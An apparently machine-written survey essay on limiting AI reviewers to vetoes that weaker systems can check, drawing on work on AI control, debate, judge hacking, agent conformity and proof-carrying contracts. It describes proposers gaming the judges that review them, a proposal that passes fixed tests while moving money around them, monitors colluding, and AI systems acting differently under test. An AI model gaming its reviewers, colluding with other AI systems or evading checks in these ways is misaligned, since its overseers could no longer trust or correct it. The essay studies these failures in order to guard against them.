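# Restricting AI reviewers to vetoes that weaker systems can verify

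## What a restricted mandate is and which problem it answers

A restricted mandate limits the reasons for which one AI system may block what another proposes. It is used in safety designs where several AI systems share a decision, so that no single system decides alone. The proposer, usually the most capable system, puts forward an action or plan. The reviewer can block the proposal but cannot act in the proposer's place. The reviewer's mandate is the set of grounds on which it may block. An open-ended mandate lets the reviewer refuse anything it judges harmful, while a restricted mandate lets it refuse only when the proposal fails a stated test. Designers choose tests, called checkable criteria, that a simple or weaker system can run reliably without trusting the proposer's account.

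The reviewer has a veto in the strict sense. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) draws lessons for AI from nuclear non-proliferation, research ethics boards and export controls. It requires a veto to apply at a specific decision point and to be binding, so a reviewer that can only comment on a plan does not have one.

*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) describes a simple version for company computer systems. Language-model agents diagnose problems and draft plans. A policy engine, which is ordinary software that always gives the same answer to the same input, accepts or rejects each plan under a set of signed policies. A separate layer issues permission to act only after the engine accepts the plan. In one example, the agents propose changing network routing to raise a conversion rate. The engine rejects the plan because a policy forbids any routing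 change during a deployment, whether or not the change would raise the rate, and the agents must find another solution.

In a harder case, an AI system manages a city's budget. A finance official must approve every transfer of money between departments, and transfers wait two weeks for a signature. The system proposes replacing the official's approval with an automated one. A second, less capable AI system may veto the change, but it cannot reproduce the first system's spending forecasts and may not understand the argument based on them. The problem is deciding which of the second system's objections should count.

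### What an instruction to protect control leaves open

The obvious instruction to the reviewer, to protect human control over the city's money, doesn't specify whose control to protect or at what level. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) observe that even writers who discuss loss of control at length do not first establish what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and say it is always relative to who holds it and at what level. By that definition, the proposal may take control from the finance official, who no longer stops individual transfers, and give some to the elected council, whose spending decisions now take effect on time.

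*Human-controllable AI* (2025) sets a stricter rule for high-risk uses, where humans must make the final determination and AI may only support them. If a city's budget counts as high-risk, the proposal breaks this rule. By contrast, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats control as a property of the whole arrangement of people and machines, and notes that a person may approve a decision without being able to evaluate it. An official who signs two hundred transfers a day without reading them provides very little protection, and an automated step with tight limits and good monitoring might provide more.

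Another reason to keep the official is unrelated to the quality of the decisions. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states stay roughly responsive to citizens partly because they need people to run them, and that replacing those people step by step could erode human influence without any AI system seizing power. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this thesis. If the thesis holds, even a perfectly well-behaved budget system would not remove the worry, because Kulveit and colleagues think it is not enough for individual AI systems to be aligned with their designers' intentions.

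So an AI system ordered to protect human control has to choose among these accounts before it can veto anything, and that choice determines what it vetoes. If a single system made this choice for everyone, it would hold much of the power that the order was supposed to leave with people.

### Dividing the power, and the collusion objection

One remedy is to avoid having a single guardian. *resilience via fragmented power*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers an AI "policeman" that stops other AI systems from accumulating power. This works only if its builders can align the policeman well and the first organisation to develop a powerful system wants to use it that way. The post calls both conditions risky to depend on.

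In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Eric Drexler proposes a division of labour in which some AI systems compete to draft and criticise plans. Humans choose among the plans, with advice from systems that compete to find problems. Specialised agents carry out the chosen plan in small increments while other systems monitor them and report to humans. People need not trust any one component, because a successful deception would require many of them to coordinate. Drexler argues that such coordination is easy when there are few systems, when they have similar histories and objectives, when they communicate freely, and when decisions are repeated and visible to all of them. Designers can arrange the opposite conditions and often have ordinary reasons to do so, since diverse critics also catch more honest mistakes.

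Holden Karnofsky describes something close to a restricted mandate in *High-level hopes for AI alignment*. He borrows an analogy in which an eight-year-old must hire an adult to run a trillion-dollar company, and some of the candidates are manipulative. If the candidates criticise one another, the child may have to verify only basic factual claims. Karnofsky thinks this could fail if the candidates coordinate against the child or if their dispute becomes too hard for the child to referee.

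Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect AIs that oversee each other to coordinate. On their book's website, under the heading *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, they compare the plan to a few children who nominally govern a city of feuding sociopaths and pay informers from a treasure chest. The arrangement lasts until the sociopaths can take the chest. They also ask whether the monitors would be smart enough to understand every trick the monitored systems might use, yet dumb enough that nobody need fear betrayal by the monitors themselves.

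Neither side has demonstrated its case. Drexler's conditions make it plausible that some arrangements would resist collusion, but nobody has tested them on systems far more capable than their designers, and the city of sociopaths is only an analogy. A restricted mandate is best understood as a reply to the dilemma about monitors. It keeps the monitor dumb and gives it a task that a dumb monitor can do. A program that compares a number with a limit has no stake in the outcome and cannot be bribed, so collusion would have to work through the program's inputs or through whoever writes its criteria. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* likewise concedes that its separation of powers has value only if the powers cannot combine to get round the policies, and only while intact components attest to what the policy engine receives.

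Division can also fail without collusion. Suppose three reviewers each miss one harmful proposal in ten. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same proposal one time in a thousand. If two of them adopt the third's view, all three miss one in ten, and if all three adopt the proposer's view, their vetoes add nothing. Experiments give some reason to expect such deference. Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) found in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* that models defer to more capable peers, and *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that they defer on tasks they find hard. Even without deference, using AI to verify AI can produce false confidence when checker and doer share the same failure modes, as *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns.

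### Finding an answer and checking one

A weaker system can catch a stronger one's mistakes wherever checking an answer takes less ability than finding it. For example, the number 8,633 is the product of two primes. Someone who tries the primes in order (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) needs twenty-four attempts to reach 89, the first one that divides it, but checking the claim that 8,633 is 89 times 97 takes one multiplication.

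The gap between the work of finding a factor and the work of checking it grows with the size of the number. In September 2026 an engineer, Eric Lu, published a 130-digit factor of RSA-260, a 260-digit number from an old list of public challenges. Gudipati (2026), in *50286...78379 (130-digits)*, an entry in an online catalogue of primes, dates the previous record to February 2020. The search may have taken at least seven months, by a colleague's account in Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*, but anyone can confirm the result with one division. Lu disclosed almost nothing about the method beyond a remark, perhaps a joke, about paper and pencil, but the check doesn't depend on the method. A checkable criterion needs the same property, so that the reviewer can ignore the proposer's explanation.

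Nobody has proved that factoring must stay hard. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected methods. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026) interpreted a US National Security Agency advisory from the same week as pointing to elliptic curves, which don't rely on factoring. He wrote that RSA encryption, which does, "might" be fine as a stopgap. A reviewer needs its findings to be easy to check, but they don't have to be hard to produce. If factoring became easy tomorrow, one division would still confirm a factor.

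It is less clear how far the advantage extends beyond arithmetic. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) gives Sudoku as an example where solving takes a long search and checking is trivial, but notes that for some other tasks checking takes almost as much effort as solving. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models judge the individual steps of their own solutions to hard mathematical problems. The models' verdicts agreed with human annotators more often than their steps were correct, and the paper suggests that verifiers may not need to be as powerful as the systems they check. The result supports this only weakly, because a model that approved every step would already agree with the annotators exactly as often as its steps were correct. Each model also checked itself rather than a stronger one.

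"Is this good for the city?" is a question with little or no such advantage. To answer it the reviewer would have to forecast which bad transfers the official would have stopped, how departments will behave once they learn the automated rule, and what the council would want in a bad year. That is much the same work as the proposer's, and the reviewer is worse at it. A restricted mandate substitutes a different question: does the proposal meet conditions A, B and C? The city might write them like this:

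- A: a named finance official can restore human approval within one working day, without the budget system's cooperation.
- B: every automated approval enters a log that the city's auditor can read and the budget system cannot alter.
- C: the automated step cannot approve a transfer above 50,000 euros.

A weaker system can test C by submitting a transfer of 50,001 euros to a copy of the payment software. It can test B by reading the access permissions and trying to change an entry, and it can test A by running a drill. None of these tests requires a forecast, and no argument in the proposal, however good, can change their results.

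### Missed harm and false refusal

A reviewer can let through a proposal that does damage (a missed harm) or block one that would do none (a false refusal). The city's conditions allow both errors. Suppose the official keeps the power to restore human approval, but after three years nobody in the finance office remembers how to assess a transfer. Conditions A, B and C all hold, but the city has lost the control they were meant to preserve. Now suppose restoring human approval would take two working days, and the extra day would never matter. The proposal fails condition A, so the city loses a harmless improvement.

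Coverage is the share of the relevant harms that the criteria can express and detect. Suppose, as an illustration, that 1,000 proposals reach the reviewer in a year and 40 of them would do harm. With coverage of 60 per cent, the reviewer stops 24 harmful proposals and misses 16. If the criteria also block 5 per cent of the 960 harmless proposals, they produce 48 false refusals, twice the number of harms stopped. Because harmful proposals are rare here, even a small error rate among the harmless ones produces most of the refusals. If dropping one condition from the criteria lowers coverage to 50 per cent and the false refusal rate to 2.5 per cent, the reviewer misses 20 harms instead of 16 and wrongly blocks 24 proposals instead of 48. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad the four extra harms are.

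The effect of replacing open-ended judgement with fixed criteria is harder to predict, because missed harms and false refusals can each increase or decrease. Reviewers will miss harms that the criteria don't cover, but a persuasive proposer will be less able to talk them out of a sound objection. Vague suspicion no longer counts as grounds for refusal, which reduces false refusals, but the wording of a condition can add new ones by covering cases its drafters didn't foresee.

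People who build automatic checks already accept missing some good results so that they can trust the ones that pass. Epoch AI's *Improve the Best-known Classical Factorization Algorithms* poses the open problem of writing a program that factors numbers faster than the best known classical methods. The verifier requires so large a margin that any positive score very likely reflects a real breakthrough. Epoch AI acknowledges that the verifier could therefore reject notable improvements.

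### Four ways to restrict a veto

Under the proof design, the proposer must supply a certificate, meaning finite evidence such as a mathematical proof. A program then mechanically checks the certificate against a specification, the precise statement of what must hold. This design is attractive because, as *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) puts it, "a proof checker cannot be flattered", but the guarantee holds only if everything it relies on, called the trusted base, works correctly.

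Decomposition splits one large judgement into small questions that weaker systems can answer separately, such as who can edit the city's log and whether any approvals are missing from it.

A hard constraint is a prohibition that no argument or expected benefit can override. For example, a city might forbid any change that removes the official's power to restore the old procedure, no matter how much the proposer expects the change to save.

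Default-deny blocks everything that the rules do not expressly permit. The city's automated approval step would fail under it unless someone had already added that kind of change to the permitted list. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) describes a similarly cautious validator, which checks a limited number of claims from a fixed list of types. If an audit begins and the validator has no budget to check even one claim, it treats the outcome as inconclusive and rejects the action.

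## The case for open-ended judgement, and how well weaker reviewers exercise it

People write a reviewer's criteria before they see the proposals it will judge. Condition C, for example, sets a limit of 50,000 euros on the city's automated transfers. Suppose the budget system later proposes that departments settle what they owe each other by internal invoice, and that the software pay these invoices automatically. The software does not class an invoice as a transfer, so an automatic payment of 400,000 euros meets conditions A, B and C. A reviewer confined to those conditions has to let the proposal through, whereas one with an open-ended mandate can object that the invoice moves money between departments just as a transfer would.

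The proposer need not intend to deceive anyone. A system that searches thousands of plans for one that saves money and passes three tests will tend to end up with plans like this one, because the tests remove the more obvious candidates. A more capable system will find such plans more often because it searches better. Some harms are also new. Once suppliers learn how the automated step decides, they may shape their bills to suit it, which people writing conditions for a human official had no reason to consider. An open-ended reviewer could object as soon as it noticed the pattern, while a restricted one would have to wait until somebody amended its criteria.

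### Incomplete contracts, rules and standards

Economists and lawyers know this difficulty from contracts. A contract is incomplete when it does not state what the parties must do in every circumstance. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, because the parties cannot foresee everything, drafting takes time, and courts could not verify some of the things the parties care about. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies this idea to the reward function, the numerical measure of success that developers give an AI system. In one of its examples, a robot earns reward for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase stands in its path and the reward function does not take vases into account, the robot knocks the vase over. A human worker whose contract does not mention vases would walk round it, because law and custom supply implied terms that fill the gap.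 The paper concludes that AI systems need some way of filling gaps as people do.

A fixed list of criteria has no implied terms, and an open-ended mandate is one way to supply them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also draw on a result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that when employees have several tasks, strong rewards for the tasks an employer can measure pull effort away from those it cannot. A proposer whose success depends on passing three tests is in much the same position.

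In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal economist Louis Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by when someone decides what the law requires. Lawmakers settle a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, in advance, while a standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, leaves a court to decide after the event. Rules take more work to write and standards take more work to apply, so the better choice depends largely on how often the question comes up. Suppose a rule takes 200 hours to write and six minutes to apply, while a standard takes 20 hours to write and two hours to apply. The rule takes less total time from the 95th case onward. For a kind of proposal that reaches the reviewer twice a year, the standard takes less total time for more than forty years.

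AI reviewers change this calculation because a language model can apply a standard in seconds. If a rule and a standard both take six minutes to apply, the extra work of writing the rule saves no time later. The case for open-ended judgement is therefore stronger for AI systems than for courts, if we count only the work required.

Kaplow also argues that, contrary to a common complaint, rules don't always cover too much and too little. A simple rule does, but a rule can contain as many exceptions as its drafters can think of, and a court that applies a standard may look at only a few facts. The city could therefore add invoices, loans and anything else somebody foresees to condition C, though a longer list brings more errors of its own. But his comparison assumes a court competent to decide what the standard means. If one side can easily mislead the court, "excessive speed" comes to mean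 whatever the better advocate wants.

Anthropic mainly chose judgement over rules for its Claude models. Its January 2026 constitution, which it uses in training and announced in *Claude's new constitution*, replaced a list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways. It kept firm rules for a few especially high-stakes matters. Anthropic argues that rules fail to anticipate every situation, and that a model that follows them rigidly can do harm where they no longer serve their purpose. It considers rules the better choice where errors would have severe consequences, where individual judgement may not be robust enough, and where the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation.

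All of that describes a weak reviewer facing a strong proposer. The constitution governs a capable model that understands its own task, so it supports open-ended judgement for the proposer more than for the reviewer. Anthropic generally wants even Claude to put not undermining human oversight ahead of its other aims, because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values.

### What debate does for a weak judge

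The case for an open-ended mandate depends on the empirical claim that a weaker reviewer judges well enough for its objections to do more good than harm. Researchers have mostly tested this with debate, in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker model decides between them. In theory, this helps the judge because a lie is harder to defend than to expose.

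Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate with human judges and weaker AI judges. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, in three turns of at most 100 words each. Judges chose a statement, read the debate and chose again. About half the judges began with a mistaken belief about the general topic, which let the researchers measure persuasion both towards the truth and away from it.

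The human experiments produced 507 judgements under five arrangements. Among people who read a debate and judged alone, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, where guessing would score 50 per cent. When a single AI expert argued for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, which is no detectable change. The largest gain came from pooling people's votes and giving more weight to the confident ones, which raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

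AI judges benefited less reliably from debate. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent accuracy after reading the debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, narrowly missing statistical significance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5. In a further experiment, the researchers instructed AI judges to hold a true or a false general belief. Debate moved Claude Sonnet 4 further towards its assigned belief. Its accuracy rose from 91.4 to 93.4 per cent with the true belief and fell from 13.1 to 8.1 with the false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with the false belief, but debate still raised its accuracy only from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent.

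Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. Many of these facts were probably in the AI judges' training data, so debate had little to add. The debater was also not much stronger than the commercial models that judged it, and all of these models are now well behind the best. So although the experiment reveals a weakness in AI judges, it does not measure how large that weakness would be if the debater were much stronger than the judge.

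Other judges did better in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), which used programming problems and abstract logic puzzles whose answers a program can mark. A stronger model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. In three of the five pairings of strong and weak models, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher with the critic than when it was given only the proposer's defence of its answer. In the other two, the critic made no detectable difference. The score gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones.

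Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong and the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to check. In the pairings without a gain, judges tended to summarise the critic's statements as evidence, and they checked less after reading a critique. The gains came mostly from judges approving fewer wrong answers. Further rounds of rebuttal added no measurable benefit, so a single independent critique was enough. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings is a small sample.

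Judges in the two experiments differed in how well they could check an argument. When a critic names an input on which a computer program fails, the judge can work through it. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, a debater might assert something about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, and a judge who did not know the history could only decide whether it sounded plausible. Free judgement worked best where the judge could turn an objection into a check, which is the principle behind a restricted mandate. But the critic devised those checks for the case at hand, which a reviewer limited to a fixed list of criteria could not do.

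### Judges that a proposer learns to satisfy

Developers may use the verdicts of a reviewer with a veto to train the next version of the proposer, which can then learn what its reviewer approves. Researchers call it judge hacking when training raises a judge's approval without raising the quality of the work.

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on grade-school arithmetic problems. The models were rewarded according to how confident an AI judge was that their answers were correct. The judge saw the problem and the solution but not the right answer. With a judge of 3 billion parameters, approval of the smaller model's answers to fresh problems rose from 57 to 91 per cent over 150 training steps, while the share of right answers fell from 33 to 25 per cent. With a judge of 1 billion parameters, approval reached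 100 per cent and accuracy dropped to 2 per cent. When Wang instead rewarded the models for matching the known answers, the larger model's accuracy rose by about five points, a gain that no AI judge had produced. The smaller model showed no clear improvement.

One of the accepted answers was to a problem that asked how many pictures three children drew altogether. The model correctly worked out that they drew 5, 8 and 28, but gave the total as 31. The best judge in the main experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model, approved the solution. A program that only repeated the addition would have got 41 and rejected it.

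If how badly training corrupts a judge depends on the gap in ability between the judge and the trained model, every improvement in the proposer weakens the reviewer. If it depends on the judge's own ability, a good reviewer might hold up against a much stronger proposer. Wang found that the better a judge could tell right from wrong at the start, the less deeply training fooled it. The evidence on speed is less clear. In two comparisons planned in advance, the judge with the larger advantage over the trained model was fooled sooner, by a factor of 3.5 in one of them, which is the opposite of what the gap explanation predicts. But twelve combinations of judge and model were too few to separate the explanations statistically. In all but one of them the judge was at least as large as the model in training, so the experiment provides little evidence about weaker reviewers.

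### Judging plans without a known right answer

Most proposals important enough to need a reviewer, such as a budget reform, have no right answer that anyone can look up beforehand. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested judgement of this sort on proposals for AI safety research. They asked models which proposal in each of 92 pairs experienced researchers preferred. To get usable labels, they had the researchers discuss their disagreements and revise their scores, then kept only judgements in which the researchers reported strong confidence. They estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with the labels 77 per cent of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with them 60 per cent of the time.

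Fable 5 had the highest score of the frontier models in the test, and the lowest score was about 41 per cent. The test had only 92 pairs, so a model that guessed at random would score between about 40 and 60 per cent 95 per cent of the time. Fable 5's result is at the edge of what chance could produce, and the 41 per cent score is not evidence that a model prefers the worse option.

A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* thought the test underrated both people and models. The commenter estimated that the researchers spent roughly ten minutes on each proposal, and Fable 5 used little text for its reasoning and could not search the web. A serious review of a city's finances would allow more time. But a reviewer that must rule on a thousand proposals a year may well work under similar limits. The labels also record researchers' preferences, which are not quite the same as how well the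 research would turn out.

### Deference to a label, an argument or a majority

A reviewer can also reach the right verdict and then abandon it because of who disagrees, what they argue, or how many of them there are. Each of these causes calls for a different remedy.

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the starkest result on labels. In its experiment, a chain of five AI agents chose a treatment for a patient. One agent applied clinical guidelines and recommended the right plan. The next played a senior clinician with strong biases and recommended a wrong one. A process auditor then checked the record, and a summariser issued the decision. The clinician gave the same advice in both versions of the experiment, but the instructions to the auditor and the summariser differed. When the instructions did not mention the clinician's standing,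 the chain chose the wrong plan in 0 of 10 runs. When the instructions described the clinician as highly experienced, the chain chose the wrong plan in 10 of 10, even though the instructions also included a warning that authorities may be wrong.

The auditor's instructions confined it to fatal allergies, absolute contraindications and dosing errors, but it still supported the clinician's plan. This is a problem for restricted mandates, because an instruction in a prompt may narrow a language model's task without protecting the model from influence. A restricted mandate needs stronger enforcement, such as software that accepts only the results of the listed checks from the reviewer.

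In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, YS (2026) found that the strength of an authority made little difference to whether AI agents publicly opposed a policy. The study placed agents in 100 invented group discussions about policies such as a return to the office. Sixteen of the twenty agents in each group privately opposed the policy, whose backing ranged from a casual remark by a few peers to an order from the top. Depending on the level of backing, an average of 80 to 88 per cent of the private opponents did not oppose the policy in public, and the share was highest when the backing was weakest. A test on all 800 runs detected a difference between the levels of authority, but separate tests on the eight models found no difference for six.

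These results can both be right. Huang and colleagues compared a label with no label, whereas every discussion in the study by YS started from a policy that somebody had already endorsed. Perhaps the endorsement causes most of the conformity and the endorser's rank adds little. The tasks also differ, since only the medical case had a right answer. In addition, YS counted neutral statements as conformity. Ten runs of a single medical scenario are weak evidence of how often such a collapse would happen elsewhere.

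Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Belief in Authority*, offer a partial explanation of how titles work. They had pairs of agents compare two pieces of writing, and in one experiment they kept the conversation identical but changed the second agent's title. On one set of examples, two GPT-4o agents titled "General Public" initially agreed in 91 per cent of cases, compared with 54 per cent when the second agent was titled "Judge". The researchers conclude that agents with titles hold to their own view while the others are flexible, so a group drifts towards the titled agent's view. An impressive title might therefore help a reviewer maintain its objections, including mistaken ones.

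Removing titles does not protect a reviewer against a good argument. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 84.4 to 76.6 per cent when a single expert argued for an assigned answer. The arithmetic judge that approved a total of 31 had likewise seen only fluent working, with no title attached. The remedy here is for the reviewer to give weight only to claims it can test itself.

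A majority can also prevail without offering any argument. *LLMs Trust Their Own* reports an experiment in which twelve models each saw seven peers give the same wrong answer. On average, the models switched to the wrong answer in 13.3 per cent of trials. The figure rose to 16.7 per cent when the peers belonged to the model's own group and fell to 7.6 per cent when they belonged to another, even though one of the groupings was only an arbitrary division into blue and green. Asking the models to reason before answering halved the basic rate. A correct ally from the majority's own group made no difference, whereas among people a single ally greatly weakens a majority's influence. In one experiment by Huang and colleagues, seven agents relied on popular coverage of a false news story and three consulted specialist sources. The agent that summarised their findings accepted the story in six of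 ten runs.

The most important question about a panel of reviewers is whether a correct minority holds out. Carro and colleagues had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss a debate after reading it. Minority judges who were right gave way in 25.8 per cent of cases, and those who were wrong in 17.7 per cent. In panels of seven copies, the figures were 16.5 and 8.6 per cent. These differences were not statistically significant once the analysis allowed for how confident the judges were. The pattern reversed in panels that mixed different models. In mixed panels of seven, 11.1 per cent of correct minority judges gave way, against 27.8 per cent of mistaken ones. However, the members of the mixed panels were also given different personas, so the benefit may not come from mixing models alone.

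Requiring a consensus lowered the panels' accuracy from 49 to 44 per cent, and minority judges changed their answer in more than half of cases. A veto has an advantage here because the other reviewers cannot outvote a single objector. The advantage disappears if the objector withdraws its objection during the discussion, so reviewers should record their verdicts before they see anyone else's. This problem hardly arises for the city's condition C, because a test transfer gives the same result however many systems support the change.

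### Verifying, advising and escalating

Scientific journals and conferences face a similar choice as AI tools enter peer review. *Position: AI Should Verify, Not Judge, Scientific Work*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, opposes replacing peer review with AI reviewers. It recommends that AI tools be used primarily to verify claims and improve papers, and mainly by authors before they submit. This resembles a restricted mandate, except that in peer review other scientists still do the judging. If AI reviewers only verify the city's conditions, somebody must still judge whether the invoice scheme is a good idea, and that person may understand it no better than the AI reviewer does.

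A compromise is to let the reviewer use its judgement but veto proposals only on the checkable criteria. Any other objection goes to the proposer as advice, or to a human official who can block the proposal. In the earlier illustration, the city's criteria stopped 24 of 40 harmful proposals and wrongly blocked 48 of 960 harmless ones. Suppose the reviewer also suspects about half of the 16 harmful proposals that got through, and about a tenth of the 912 harmless ones. If it could veto on suspicion, the city would stop 8 more harmful proposals but wrongly block 91 more harmless ones. If it instead escalated its suspicions, an official would receive 99 files a year, about two a week.

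A reviewer may not need to give a verdict for this purpose. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) measured how low a probability a second model assigned to the first model's answer. On a broad multiple-choice test, this measure ranked a wrong answer as more suspect than a right one 73 per cent of the time, against 59 per cent for a measure of the first model's own uncertainty. On arithmetic problems, it also worked better than asking the second model whether the answer was correct. A signal of that quality would be a poor basis for a veto, but officials could reasonably use it to decide which files to read first. However, the models were small, and the second was about as large as the first or larger, so nobody yet knows how well the measure would work with a clearly weaker second model.

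Escalation also depends on how well the official judges the file. The study by Carro and colleagues gives some reason to send hard cases to people, because its human judges benefited from debate while many AI judges did not. But those people were right only 57.6 per cent of the time after a debate. An official with the same accuracy would stop about 5 of the 8 harmful proposals and wrongly block about 39 of the 91 harmless ones.

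People also tend to trust a system they know is usually right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told participants that a version of GPT-4 was usually but not always correct. After researching its answers online, participants became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. In another experiment, participants who read arguments for both possible answers did better on questions the model had got wrong, but not overall. An escalated file should therefore set out the reviewer's objection next to the proposer's case, so the official does not begin from the proposer's conclusion.

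The city must also decide whether escalated proposals wait while the official reads them. If they all have to wait, a reviewer that escalates everything effectively has an open-ended veto. If they go ahead in the meantime, the official's refusal may come too late to prevent irreversible damage. The city could let reversible changes proceed and hold the others for a fixed period, perhaps five working days. Condition A already tests one kind of reversibility, namely whether a named official can restore human approval within a day.

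## Requiring the proposer to supply a proof

Condition C did not catch the internal invoices because the software did not class them as transfers. The city could instead require that no payment above 50,000 euros ever moves money between departments unless a named official approves it. This rule covers invoices, loans and arrangements nobody has thought of yet, but it is harder to check than a list of forbidden actions because somebody has to work out whether a given plan could ever break it. The proof design leaves that work to the proposer.

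### Proof-carrying code

The idea comes from operating systems. A kernel, the central program of an operating system, can access all of a computer's memory. Outside programs can run faster inside the kernel, but a faulty or malicious one could do great damage there. In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), George Necula described how a kernel can safely accept a program from a stranger:

1. The receiver publishes a safety policy. It states which operations a program may perform and under what conditions, what the program can rely on when it starts, and what must be true when it finishes.
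2. A fixed procedure turns the program and the policy into a single logical statement. If the statement is true, the program never breaks the policy.
3. The sender proves the statement and attaches the proof to the program.
4. The receiver works out the statement again from the program it has received, and a small checking program tests whether the attached proof really proves it.
5. If the proof passes, the receiver runs the program as often as it likes, with no further checks.

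*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) gives the example of a kernel that stores a tag and a data value for each user. A user's program may read both, but it may change the data value only when the tag is not zero. Suppose a program reads the tag, stops if the tag is zero, and otherwise writes a new data value. The procedure works backwards from the last instruction and produces, roughly, the statement that the program may read the tag and, if the tag is not zero, may write the data value. The policy grants exactly that, so the proof is short. For a program that writes without checking the tag, the procedure produces a stronger statement, that the program may write the data value whatever the tag is. The policy doesn't imply this, so no proof exists.

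The kernel refuses a program that lacks the tag test, even if the tag is never zero in practice and the program would have done no harm. This is a false refusal, but the sender can fix it by adding the test.

The receiver doesn't need to know who wrote the program. Necula points out that if someone alters the program or the proof in transit, either the check fails or the altered program still obeys the policy. A digital signature gives weaker protection, because it shows only who sent the program, and a trusted sender can still make mistakes. The receiver must trust its own policy and the checker, but the core rules of Necula's checker take only a couple of pages of code.

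Checking is also fast. Necula and Lee tested the method on packet filters, small programs that pick out the network messages an application wants. Each filter's proof had to be checked only once, which took one to three milliseconds, and the filters then ran faster than those made with rival methods. Necula and Lee automated finding the proofs for these filters but named it as the main practical difficulty, and Necula doubted that the approach would scale to programs of realistic size.

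### From programs to advanced AI

In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) apply the idea to AI systems far more capable than people. They argue that no AI, however intelligent, can prove a false statement, and that cheap, reliable hardware can check a proof whatever the aims of the AI that found it. They would extend the requirement from programs to machines. Chips would run only code that comes with a proof, and a DNA synthesis machine would not operate without a proof of safety. People would write the specifications with AI help, and AI systems would produce the code and the proofs.

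Some specifications are easy to write, such as a requirement that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. But a proof that a strand of DNA is safe would need a mathematical account of what the strand does in a human body, and biologists don't have one that works for every strand.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, make this missing part explicit. Their framework has three components:

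- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification says which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces evidence, which others can audit, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The evidence can be a proof, an upper limit on the probability of breaking the specification, or an estimate that approaches such a limit as computing power increases. The world model should include every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of including too many.

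Dalrymple and colleagues think testing alone cannot give enough confidence. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, but other drivers may later drive more aggressively around such cars. An AI system might also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. They compare the problem to bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and the rate fell below 0.4 per cent per decade once engineers had a deeper theory. But bridge engineers could measure the strength of steel and the weight of traffic, whereas a city has no comparable model of how its departments will respond to a new payment rule.

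The paper acknowledges that harm is hard to define formally. It suggests that developers use several specifications at once, or learn a range of them from data. But a proposer could learn to exploit a learned specification, much as it can an AI judge.

### How a proof-carrying contract works

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, October 2026) gives the most detailed version of the design for AI agents. It concerns agents that act through tools, for example to make payments, send documents or book hotels. The agent has to supply a proof for each tool call, but it does not have to prove anything about its own reasoning or its whole plan.

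The parties first agree on a contract that states precisely what must hold at every moment. The agent then runs inside the Airlock, a sealed software environment whose code anyone can inspect. The Airlock holds the money and documents that the contract protects, and the agent can reach the outside world only through the contract's tools. When the agent wants to act:

1. It names a tool and an input, and attaches a proof.
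2. The Airlock itself forms the statement that the proof must establish. It does so from the contract, a model of what the tool can do, and what the agent can currently see. The agent therefore cannot prove an easier statement instead.
3. A small checker tests whether the proof establishes that statement. The implementation uses the checker of Lean, a language for writing mathematics in a form that a computer can check.
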